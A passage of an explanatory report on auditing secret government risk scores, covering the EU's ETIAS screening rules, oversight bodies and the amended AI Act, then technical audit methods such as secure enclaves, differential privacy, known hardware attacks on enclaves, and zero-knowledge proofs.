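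3. If something matches, staff of the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check that the match is genuine.
4. The ETIAS National Unit of one member state examines the case and can ask for documents or an interview.
5. The National Unit grants or refuses the authorisation. It may not refuse automatically because a screening rule matched.

*Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, a critical article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, says the rules screen for security, migration and health risks. Each rule combines several indicators. The Regulation lets the Central Unit use age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. A rule might match, for example, men between 18 and 25 from one country with only a primary education. The rules do not assign points, so an application either matches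 a rule or does not.

The list of possible indicators is public, and only the combinations are secret. Someone who knew the combinations could lie about their job or education, but not easily about the nationality in their passport. An agency worried about evasion therefore has a reason to rely on nationality, age and sex, which are also the indicators most likely to raise complaints of discrimination.

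The European Commission defines the risks in legal acts, partly from statistics about groups of travellers with high rates of overstaying or refused applications. The Central Unit turns these risks into rules after consulting a Screening Board that includes the National Units, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol. Rules based on refusal statistics could lead to more refusals, which would then seem to justify the rules, as with the British visa Streaming Tool.

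Overstays are better evidence, because the Entry/Exit System, which the EU finished rolling out at its borders in April 2026, records them whether or not a screening rule matched the traveller. But people whom a National Unit refuses never travel, so nobody finds out whether they would have overstayed.

A refused applicant receives a standard notice with the legal ground (such as an illegal immigration risk), the country that made the decision and how to appeal. The notice need not include the rule that matched. An applicant who picked the wrong job category on the form might never find out that this caused the match. People who get their authorisation after a manual check learn even less, since they have no refusal to appeal.

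### No start date

ETIAS was not in operation in early December 2026. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of the year but then removed that date from the official website, according to *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (The Connexion). *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the Entry/Exit System. In mid-October, *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that a 2026 launch had become unlikely and that there was no new date. The EU has promised to announce the date several months in advance, so ETIAS is very unlikely to start before 2027.

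Until then there are no real matches to audit, so outsiders can only ask whether the rules as written are sound and whether anyone independent of Frontex will be able to check them later.

### The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board

The ETIAS Regulation created an advisory board for this purpose. Frontex lists its five members:

- Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Officer
- a representative of the forum of outside organisations that advises Frontex on fundamental rights
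- a representative of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data
- a representative of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities
- a representative of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights

The Guidance Board assesses how ETIAS affects fundamental rights and makes recommendations to the Screening Board, but it cannot block a rule. The chair elected in November 2024 came from the German data protection commissioner's office, and the deputy chair from Frontex's fundamental rights office.

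The Regulation forbids indicators based on race or ethnic origin. In a guidance note on discrimination, the Guidance Board warned that nationality and country or city of residence can stand in for these. Its example was Detroit, where about 80 percent of the population is Black. The Regulation nevertheless lists nationality and residence among the data that the Central Unit may use, so Statewatch overstates the restriction when it calls them "prohibited" indicators. The Guidance Board cannot change that list, but it can argue that a particular rule uses nationality or residence unlawfully.

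An invented example shows how the problem arises. Suppose 10,000 applicants live in Detroit, 80 percent of them Black, and a million live elsewhere in the United States, 12 percent of them Black. The rules match one in 100 applicants from Detroit and one in 1,000 from elsewhere.

| | Applicants | Matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 128,000 | 200 | 0.16% |
| Other applicants | 882,000 | 900 | 0.10% |

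Black applicants are about 1.5 times as likely to match, although no rule mentions race. The form does not ask about race either, so an auditor would have to combine each city's match rate with census figures.

The Guidance Board's later work concerns remedies and evaluation. In November 2025 the EDPS announced a guidance note on refused applicants' right to go to court. The note covers clear reasons, access to files, and openness about decisions that rely on profiling, according to *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025). It could improve on the standard notice, but national authorities and EU agencies were still examining it at the end of 2025, and they do not have to follow it. Applicants who go to court may have a stronger claim to see the criteria if judges apply the EU ruling on passenger data to ETIAS.

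In April 2026 the Guidance Board met in Warsaw and discussed how to evaluate the screening rules before and after use, according to FRA, the Agency for Fundamental Rights. An evaluation before use could estimate how many people a rule would match and whether they overstay more often. But the Entry/Exit System records nationality, sex and date of birth, not jobs, education or home cities. Frontex can therefore test a draft rule about young men of one nationality on past travellers, but it will have little data to test a rule about jobs until ETIAS has collected applications. An evaluation after use could draw on both systems, if officials approve enough matched applicants for their later overstays to be counted.

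It is unclear whether the Guidance Board sees the rules themselves. According to Frontex, the Screening Board "may" ask the Guidance Board's members for their opinion on rules and indicators. The Regulation also gives the Guidance Board access to the Central Unit's audits of its own work. Neither is a standing right to read every active rule, which NSIRA's reviewers had in Canada. A body that comments only on the rules it receives could miss their combined effect.

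The EDPS is better placed. Separately from its seat on the Guidance Board, it has investigative powers over Frontex's handling of personal data, and the Regulation requires an audit of the Central Unit at least every three years. It could ask for all the rules and the match rates for each nationality and city. Its mandate is data protection, though, so it would have to treat discrimination as part of that.

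### What the AI Act gives inspectors

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses whether a person who wants to enter the EU poses a security, irregular migration or health risk, a description that closely matches ETIAS.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table sets out the rules that matter most for secret scores, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

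| Article | Rule | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2(3) | The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | None |
| 49(4) | Law enforcement and migration systems go into a non-public part of the EU's register | None |
| 74 | Independent inspectors can see documents and data, and sometimes source code | None for secret scores |
| 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents and ask for a test | They now send requests for documents through the inspectors |
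| 78(3) | Technical documents stay with the police or migration authority that provides the system, and only cleared inspectors may read them | None |

The inspectors are "market surveillance authorities", a term from product safety law. For police and migration systems, each member state must appoint its data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees of independence. The EDPS is the authority for EU bodies, including Frontex.

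Article 78(3) of the AI Act applies the cleared-inspector model across the EU. A police or immigration authority that develops a system, or has one developed, and uses it under its own name is the system's provider, and the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors can demand immediate access to the documentation or a copy of it, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. A data protection authority with very few cleared staff will therefore barely be able to use this right.

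Inspectors can also see the data that the provider used to train and test the system. They get the source code only if they need it to check the system against the Act and other tests have proved insufficient. This order suits most audit questions but makes procedural regularity harder to establish, because an inspector who wants to know whether the agency runs the approved version must first show that the documents and tests cannot answer the question.

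### Testing at the request of an equality body

Under Article 77, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination complaints, can ask the inspectors to organise a technical test if the documents do not show whether a system breaks the law. The inspectors must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked.

Testing could get round the secrecy of the criteria. Only the inspectors' cleared staff may read the technical documentation, so an equality body presumably cannot, but it could propose a test and receive the results. For rules like those of ETIAS, the test could cover every possible profile. With 60 nationalities, five age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and ten types of job, there are 24,000 profiles if cities are left out, and a computer could run them all in moments.

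The full results would reveal every rule, so the inspectors could give the equality body only totals, such as the share of profiles that match for each nationality. They would need to weight each profile by the number of real applicants who have it, because a rule that matches one common profile can affect more people than a rule that matches 50 rare ones.

Before the Omnibus, these bodies could ask for documentation directly and only had to inform the inspectors. Now they ask the inspectors, who must obtain the documents from the provider or user of the system where necessary, without undue delay. This makes them more dependent on another authority's priorities, but a ministry that stalls will now be delaying an inspector with stronger powers. The Omnibus preserves any right these bodies have under other laws to question a ministry directly. The new wording also drops the restriction to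 listed high-risk systems, which may widen the range of documents they can ask for.

### Scores that the Act misses

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for national security, whoever uses them. An intelligence service's score is therefore not covered, and only the service's own overseers, such as France's CNCTR, can examine it. Police work is covered, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. A score that serves both the police and an intelligence service is not exclusively for national security, so the police's use of it should fall under the Act. But an inspector may struggle to challenge an agency's claim that its purpose is national security if the evidence about that purpose is classified.

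The Act's definition of AI may exclude more of these scores. An AI system has to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the Act's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, leave out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If Frontex staff write the ETIAS rules by hand, the software that applies them is probably not AI. The German police's RADAR-iTE spreadsheet would probably be excluded too. Simple scores can be as secret and unfair as complex ones, and inspectors would find them easier to check, so this is a poor basis for excluding them. Data protection law applies whether or not a score counts as AI.

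Even for systems that the Act covers, only the Commission and the inspectors can open the non-public part of the register, so a journalist cannot use it to find out that a score exists. The entries omit the description of a system's inputs and logic, and public authorities need not add the summary of their fundamental rights assessment. An inspector can learn from the register that a system exists but has to ask the agency for almost everything else.

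### Dates that favour systems already in use

The main requirements for listed high-risk systems, including border systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The postponement covers the duties on providers and users. The inspection powers are in a different part of the Act and should already apply, so for 16 months inspectors can demand technical documentation that agencies do not yet have to write.

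Article 111(2) gives systems in use before the new date a further grace period, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. The 2024 Act set 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Until then, an agency can put off the duties by leaving a poor score as it is, because substantially improving it would bring them all into effect at once.

Article 111(1) has a separate transition for AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, including ETIAS. AI components that go into service before 2 August 2027 do not have to comply until the end of 2030, so the delay to ETIAS could change which rules apply to it. If ETIAS starts with AI components in spring 2027, they will have more than three and a half years to comply. If they start after 2 December 2027, neither transition will cover them and they will have to comply from the first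 day. The Commission sets the start date, so it has some influence over when the Act's duties begin.

### The critics and the authorities

Statewatch argues that the EU is preparing to profile travellers before it has settled whether doing so is lawful. Some of its strongest evidence comes from Frontex, which warned in a March 2026 report of a growing risk that the data protection impact assessment and other required documents would not be ready. Frontex blamed "the persistence of legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked why. An auditor would start with those required documents, and CBSA's missing files show how hard an audit becomes without them.

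Statewatch is also worried about AI. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use it, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula warns that "all options are open" as to how. According to Statewatch, an eu-LISA report suggests that AI tools alone could process a decision that someone is a risk. If that means refusing an application without an official's assessment, it would break the ETIAS Regulation. In the EU ruling on passenger data, the judges banned only systems that change themselves, so Frontex could still use a statistical model to suggest rules that its staff then approve, although Statewatch reads the ruling as excluding AI from identifying risk criteria.

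The authorities can reply that an official examines every match and that the Regulation bans indicators based on race or religion. These safeguards matter, but they do not resolve the complaint about proxies such as residence, and the same officials' refusals feed into the statistics behind the rules. The Omnibus's recitals defend the postponement by stating that the changes do not reduce protection and that applying the requirements before standards exist would raise costs without good reason. That argument is fair for a company that has to guess what compliance means, but weaker for Frontex and the Commission, which have been preparing ETIAS since 2018.

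The Omnibus does make one kind of bias test easier. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this to the authorities that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI. Its recitals give the example of risk scores for public permits. An authority could check whether its score treats ethnic groups differently, if it has the data. But it may not pass the data to others, so an outside researcher could not repeat the test.

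The next ruling on ETIAS may come from the EU's Court of Justice. The Ligue des droits humains, the Belgian group behind the passenger-data case, is challenging Belgium's law on ETIAS, which defines a security risk so broadly that it includes threats to a state's international relations. The question is whether this breaches the principle that authorities may use personal data only for specified and legitimate purposes. A ruling against Belgium could narrow what the screening rules may look for, but the case does not concern who may read them.

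## Secure enclaves: running the audit where the model is kept

An authority with few security-cleared staff can make little use of the AI Act's inspection rights, but computer scientists have worked out how an auditor without clearance could test a secret score. The audit runs in a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data it processes. The auditor never sees the criteria, the agency cannot alter the audit, and only agreed statistics leave the enclave.

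On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the machine can read and change everything on it. If the audit runs on the agency's computer, the auditor has to trust the agency not to change the results, and if it runs on the auditor's, the agency has to trust the auditor not to copy the scoring model.

### From approved code to signed result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing AI models, and the protocol would need few changes to suit a risk score. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash.

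1. The auditor writes the audit code, and both sides read and approve it. The code contains no criteria, so they can publish it along with its hash.
2. The operator starts an enclave with this code. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which decrypts the data and never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor produces a remote attestation, a signed statement saying exactly which code the enclave is running. It contains the hash of the code and the public key.
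4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they approved. The agency then encrypts its criteria and records with the public key and sends them to the enclave.
5. The code scores the records and calculates the agreed statistics.
6. The enclave releases the statistics with a second attestation, which contains the hashes of the code, the criteria and the records. The auditor publishes both.

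If the agency substituted a program that always reports equal flag rates, the hash would not match and the auditor would notice at step 4. The agency would notice in the same way if the auditor had added a line that prints the weights. The auditor can also send encrypted test cases, so the agency cannot adjust the score to suit them. A judge who obtains the criteria years later can calculate their hash and check whether they are the ones the auditor tested.

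### Why the answers need limits

The answers can reveal the criteria even if nobody breaks into the enclave. The invented score has five yes/no indicators, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. An auditor who knows the indicators but not the points or the cut-off can learn the whole pass/fail rule by asking whether each profile is flagged. That rule is all someone needs to evade the score. An auditor who assumes that an extra indicator never lowers the score needs at most 20 queries.

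Restricting the auditor to totals does not keep the criteria secret. The auditor could submit 255 made-up people, with one copy of the first profile, two of the second, four of the third and so on, up to 128 copies of the eighth. If the enclave reports 132 flags, that can only be 128 + 4, so the score flags the eighth and third profiles and none of the other six. Four such totals reveal which of the 32 profiles the score flags.

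The code should therefore accept only real records and report flag rates only for groups that both sides have agreed on, such as nationalities. It must not report them for groups defined by the indicators, because everyone who has only A and C gets the same result, and the group's rate would reveal it. These rules suit an auditor who wants one table of flag rates. A good statistician will want to ask further questions after seeing the table, so the two sides will need a query budget, which limits how much all the answers together may reveal.

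An enclave with a query budget usually also adds noise, a random number, to each answer. If the true count is 1 and the noise is typically about 14, the enclave might report −9 or 20, and the auditor cannot tell whether the true count was 1 or 0. But someone who asked the same question 10,000 times and averaged the answers would reduce the noise to about 0.14, so noise cannot hide the true count without a query budget.

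The standard way to set the budget is differential privacy. It requires that, for any one person and any possible answer,

probability of the answer with that person's record ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the answer without it,

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more protection. For a count, noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε is enough, if it follows a particular bell-like curve, the Laplace distribution. If *k* questions share the budget equally, the noise in each answer rises to √2 × *k* ÷ ε. A budget of 1 shared among ten questions gives noise of about 14.

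Suppose again that an agency flags 20 percent of one nationality and 10 percent of another, and that the auditor knows how many people the agency screened. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the measured gap, in percentage points, for a budget of 1.

| People screened in each group | No noise | One question | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
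| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With ten questions, the noise hides the ten-point gap in groups of 200, but the gap is still clear in groups of 1,000. The problem is worst for rare flags. Canadian officers targeted 552 people under national security scenarios in 2016–17. If those people came from 50 countries, the average would be about 11 per nationality, which is less than the noise.

An agency that sets the privacy budget can make the audit useless without refusing any request. If it cut the budget from 1 to 0.1, the noise alone would add an error of about 20 points to the measured gap between two groups of 1,000. Someone else should set the budget, or the law should at least set a minimum.

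Noise also protects people better than it protects criteria, because differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about one person and a scoring rule applies to everybody. If 400 real people have only indicators A and C, noise of 14 cannot hide whether the score flagged all of them or none, so the ban on groups defined by indicators is still necessary.

### The Christchurch Call trial

The best-known trial of remote auditing, which came out of the Christchurch Call, used noise and budgets but no enclave. Governments and internet companies adopted the Call after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. They pledged to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online and to review whether platforms' algorithms steer users towards it. Outsiders could not easily help with the review because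 the platforms were unwilling to hand over user data and trade secrets. In 2022 the Call began to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data remotely.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the trial worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company loaded a secure server with data linking each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. It gave the researchers mock data to write and test their code with. They then submitted a proposed question and their code, and Dailymotion reviewed both before letting the code run on the real data.

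LinkedIn offered about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise. LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each researcher. Four outside researchers had queried the two platforms by the time this phase ended in November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

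OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. It also reports that the top 10 percent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 percent of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly. These findings concern secret algorithms, but not terrorist content, which was the reason for the Call.

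The trial was also easier than an audit of a migration score would be. Noise hardly matters in 70 million rows, but it would matter for the Home Office's marriage tool, which had processed fewer than 500 couples for some nationalities. The companies had also agreed to take part. They could reject any question, set the budgets, and supplied the data. Without an attestation, the researchers had to trust that the answers came from the approved code. A ministry may be as reluctant as a company to approve an awkward question. Beers and Toner want legislation that would make owners accept important research they would rather decline.

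OpenMined has since added an enclave to its software, in a trial with an AI company and a British government institute.

### A fairness audit inside enclaves

Park, Kim and Lim (2022), in *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing*, built a system that comes closer to auditing a risk score. One enclave collects test records from several owners, including protected characteristics such as sex or race. A second holds the model and scores the records. A third compares the results across groups and issues a certificate if the differences are small enough. The model's owner reveals only the model's predictions and a hash of the enclave that holds the model.

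They tested the fairness calculations on five public datasets, one of which, COMPAS, comes from a risk score that American courts have used for defendants. The calculations took between 6 and 29 percent longer in an enclave than normally, but never more than about an eighth of a second. Scoring some 13,500 people in an enclave took between 1.2 and 2.4 times as long as usual, and under seven seconds even for the slowest model. Computing power is therefore no obstacle for scores like RADAR-iTE or the marriage tool.

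The experiment did not involve an agency with a reason to cheat, and Park and colleagues left out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as patterns of memory use. They used SGX enclaves, which Intel plans to phase out in favour of a newer type, TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware).

### When the agency owns the machine

If the enclave is on the agency's own computer, agency staff can open the case. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that require this kind of access. WireTap and Battering RAM broke SGX enclaves on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer memory and to the current enclaves of Intel and AMD. Each attack used a small device fitted between the processor and the memory. TEE.fail's device cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets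 DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way these processors encrypt memory, which makes the same data in the same place always look the same once encrypted. Only a change to the hardware can fix this weakness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer device that makes the processor read old data as if they were current and can forge attestations on Intel's TDX.

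When an agency audits itself on its own machine, the danger is that attacks on the enclave can extract the keys that sign attestations. The agency already knows the criteria, so it gains nothing by using the attacks to read them. But with a genuine key, it could certify, without running anything, that the approved code had run and found no disparity.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said the attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to list the flaws in the public register of vulnerabilities. It recommended an extra protection on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. Intel held the same position after TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD announced no fix because it also considers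 such attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

Intel did update its lists of revoked certificates after the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. A checker who uses an old copy of the lists will still accept the fakes, and Intel can revoke a key only if it learns that somebody has stolen it.

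Even when they work as designed, AMD's enclaves require users to trust whoever physically hosts the machine, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Trusting the host is reasonable for a company that rents computers in a distant data centre and mainly fears hackers, but in an audit the host is the agency being audited. An enclave on the agency's premises still prevents easier kinds of cheating, such as editing the audit code or the results, and forging an attestation would take deliberate fraud by several skilled people. Most agencies would probably not attempt that. But British officials misled a judge about closed evidence in 2023, so an auditor should not rely on the agency's good faith.

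*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral party host the machine, and suggests a cloud company because outsiders can hardly get into its data centres. Classified records probably could not go to an ordinary commercial cloud, so a court of audit or a data protection authority with a secure computer room might host the machine instead.

Moving the machine does not solve every problem, because an attestation identifies the software but not where it is running. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert data to a different machine under all seven methods they tested for tying an attestation to a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An agency could check a genuine enclave and then send its criteria to a compromised computer. Intel says platform owners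 can prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This would help if both sides checked it before sending anything.

Another precaution is to run the audit on enclaves from two manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to forge the result but, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, would need to break only one to steal the criteria.

### A computer in a guarded room

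A simple alternative needs no special hardware. The auditor buys a new computer, loads the approved code and takes it to a guarded room at the agency. The computer never connects to a network. Agency staff copy the criteria and records onto it while the auditor watches, the code runs, and both sides read the one-page result. Neither side is left alone with the computer during the audit. The agency then keeps or destroys the drive.

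| | Enclave at the agency | Enclave at a neutral host | Auditor's computer in a guarded room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could fake the result | The agency, by tampering with the hardware | The host, by tampering with the hardware | The auditor, or the agency if nobody is watching |
| Who could steal the criteria | Nobody who lacks them now, unless the code leaks them | The host, by tampering with the hardware | The auditor, by hiding a copy |
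| Whom both sides must trust | The chip manufacturer | The chip manufacturer and the host | Each other's guards |
| Repeating the audit | Remotely | Remotely | Another visit |

OpenMined, which promotes remote analysis, objects that secure facilities restrict the research, expose researchers to legal liability and make studies hard to repeat. According to the British government's case study, an on-site auditor also depends on the owner's rules and resources. These drawbacks are serious for academics who want to study a social media platform, but they matter less for a police spreadsheet that an inspector could test in an afternoon once a year.

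The enclave is more useful when the score changes often or when several bodies want to test it. CBSA could run the same approved code on every new passenger scenario before switching it on, without an inspector visiting each time. The agency and the auditor can also combine the two methods by sealing an enclave machine in a room that neither can enter alone, so the agency can't attach a device to the machine and the auditor can't read the criteria.

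### What the enclave cannot check

The enclave processes whatever records the agency sends. Suppose the Home Office has records on 2,000 couples of one nationality, 400 of whom failed the triage, and 2,000 of another, 200 of whom failed. The failure rates are 20 percent and 10 percent. If the Home Office leaves 222 of the failed couples out of the first file, 178 of the remaining 1,778 failed, which is also 10 percent. The enclave would then put a valid signature on a result that shows no gap.

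Records held by others can expose such an omission. Registrars refer couples to the Home Office, so they could send their own lists to the enclave in encrypted form, and the code could report how many couples are missing from the Home Office's file. Airlines could do the same for passenger screening. For RADAR-iTE, the police create most of the records, so an auditor would have little to compare them with.

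False entries also increase the number of people an auditor must test, and Park and colleagues calculated by how much when some records give the wrong group, such as the wrong nationality. Suppose an auditor accepts a gap of up to ten points between two groups' error rates, measures a gap of five, wants 95 percent certainty, and has half as many people in one group as in the other. Their formula requires about 3,500 people in the smaller group if every entry is right. If up to 0.5 percent may be wrong, it requires about 84,000, and at 1 percent no amount of data is enough. This is the worst case, in which all the errors push the result the same way, but an agency that falsified entries would choose them to do that.

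Agencies may offer artificial records instead of real ones to protect people's privacy. These are fine for writing the audit code, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that they can miss the social disparities auditors are looking for. The flag rates in the journalists' artificial data for Rotterdam, for example, hid the model's penalty for women. The paper recommends remote analysis of real, complete data.

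The agency could also send the enclave a different scoring model from the one it uses. The code can test for this by rescoring past cases and comparing the results with the letters people received, and a published commitment can bind the agency to one model in advance.

Someone still has to read the indicators to judge whether a gap between nationalities is justified, but the enclave can reduce how many they need to read. The code could remove one indicator at a time and report how much the gap shrinks, identifying each indicator only by number. If the gap almost disappeared without indicator 3, someone would need to read only that one, and would need a clearance if the agency insists on secrecy.

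## Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave can audit a secret score efficiently, but both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever holds the machine. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a method that relies on mathematics instead. The agency first publishes a commitment, a short value that lets others detect any later change to its secret rule. It then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a secret is true and reveal nothing else about the secret. Anyone could check that the agency had applied the same predetermined rule to everybody, without learning the rule.

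### Fixing the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope. For the invented score, the envelope would hold the points for indicators A to E (30, 25, 20, 15 and 10) and the cut-off of 50. The agency adds a long random number, calculates the hash of all seven numbers and publishes the hash in an official journal. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the rule from the hash, and binding, meaning that the agency cannot find a second rule that fits the same hash.

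Without the random number, the hash would not keep the rule secret. If the points and the cut-off are multiples of five up to 100, there are about 82 million possible rules. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches.

Publishing the hash early helps protect people from a rule written to target them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their tax returns will contain and writes a rule that selects them. This is much harder if the authority must publish the hash long before the returns arrive.

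The agency could still publish a meaningless number, or destroy the random number that opens the commitment. A court that ordered it to open the commitment would discover this and, Kroll and colleagues suggest, could assume the worst about the missing rule. But by then the agency might have scored people for years. If it has to supply a zero-knowledge proof with every decision, the problem is discovered immediately, because it cannot produce the proof without the rule and the random number used to make the hash.

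### From a score to equations

Proof systems work on equations, so the agency has to rewrite the score as equations. Let *a* to *e* be 1 if the indicator applies and 0 if it does not, let *w*₁ to *w*₅ be the secret points, and let *t* be the secret cut-off. The result *f* is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The equation *a*(*a* − 1) = 0 holds only if *a* is 0 or 1, and the agency needs one like it for each of the other yes/no values. The total is

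*S* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*c* + *w*₄*d* + *w*₅*e*.

The comparison with the cut-off takes a trick, because an equation cannot express "at least". The agency adds seven more secret values, *h*₀ to *h*₆, each of them 0 or 1, and proves that

*f*(*S* − *t*) + (1 − *f*)(*t* − 1 − *S*) = *h*₀ + 2*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ + … + 64*h*₆.

The right-hand side can be any whole number from 0 to 127. The first person in the invented example scored 50 and got a flag, so the left-hand side is 0. The second scored 40 and got none, so the left-hand side is 50 − 1 − 40 = 9, which is 1 + 8. If the agency claimed that the first person had not reached the cut-off, the left-hand side would be 50 − 1 − 50 = −1, which the right-hand side cannot equal because it is never negative.

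The whole score takes about 20 equations per person. Further equations calculate the hash of the rule, which ties the secret points and cut-off to the published commitment. A machine-learning model can be converted into equations in much the same way. Multiplications translate directly, and steps that are hard to write as arithmetic become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

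The agency must now convince a verifier, who could be anyone, that it knows secret values that satisfy every equation. Many systems do this with the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose four people's results are flag, flag, no flag, flag, and the agency claims a total of three flags. If we number the people (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + *xy* gives all four results. The check then goes as follows:

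1. The agency adds up *g* over *y* only and sends the line 2 − *x*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 1 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5, for which the line gives −3. The agency sends *g*(5, *y*) = −4 + 5*y*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets −4 + 1 = −3, as required.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, for which the second line gives 31. The agency opens its commitment to *g* at the single point (5, 7), and the value there is 31.

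An agency that claimed four flags would have to send a false line at the first step. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the verifier would miss the lie only if it happened to pick that point. In real systems the verifier picks from so many numbers that this practically never happens. A sum over a million people takes only 20 rounds. The agency also masks its messages with random numbers so that they do not leak the results. In most systems it calculates the verifier's "random" choices from a hash of its own messages, which lets anybody check the proof later without talking to the agency.

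*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three properties that auditors need from a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that the verifier always accepts a true statement if both sides follow the protocol. Soundness means that a cheating agency has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether someone who does not know the secret could write messages that look just like those in a real exchange. If so, the real messages reveal nothing about the secret.

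Zero knowledge covers only the proof, so people can still work out part of the rule by comparing their results.

### Three statements an agency could prove

The first statement is that the agency used the same rule for everyone. A flagged traveller would receive a letter with separate commitments to the rule, her data and her result, and a proof that applying the rule to the data gives the result. She would compare the commitment to the rule with the one in the official journal. If other people's letters contain the same value, the agency used the same rule for them.

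The letter could also help her correct mistakes. Suppose the agency commits to forty facts about each traveller and gives thirty-five of them a weight of zero. It could then show all forty entries to the woman whose file wrongly contains C, and she would spot the error without learning which entries count. This works only for facts the agency is willing to show her, so it would not help with a report from an informant.

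The agency could also prove that the rule ignores a forbidden characteristic. If nationality is a sixth indicator with points *w*₆, the agency would prove that *w*₆ = 0. For a more complicated model, Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that the result would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed. Such proofs would have let anyone check the Home Office's assurance that the secret marriage indicators use no protected characteristics, but not whether the indicators discriminate indirectly.

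The last of the three statements concerns flag rates. The agency commits to a dataset that records each person's group and indicators, and proves that the rates in two groups differ by no more than a bound θ. If it flagged *F*₁ of *n*₁ people in one group and *F*₂ of *n*₂ in the other, the statement is

|*F*₁*n*₂ − *F*₂*n*₁| ≤ θ*n*₁*n*₂,

which is the usual comparison of rates with the divisions multiplied out. For 400 flags among 2,000 people and 200 among another 2,000, the left-hand side is 400,000. A bound of five percentage points allows only 200,000, so the agency could not produce a proof. A bound of ten points allows exactly 400,000, so it could. Whoever chooses the bound largely decides the outcome, and that should not be the agency. There is also little reason to hide the rates themselves, since nobody can use them to evade the score. The agency could publish them and use the proof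 to show that they are correct.

*ZK-SR117 (2026)* proposes a similar scheme for American banks, which would prove to their supervisor that their lending models treat groups alike. To save computation, a bank would prove the size of the gap between groups from committed histograms (summary counts), without running the model on every loan. Someone would still have to check that the histograms match the loans.

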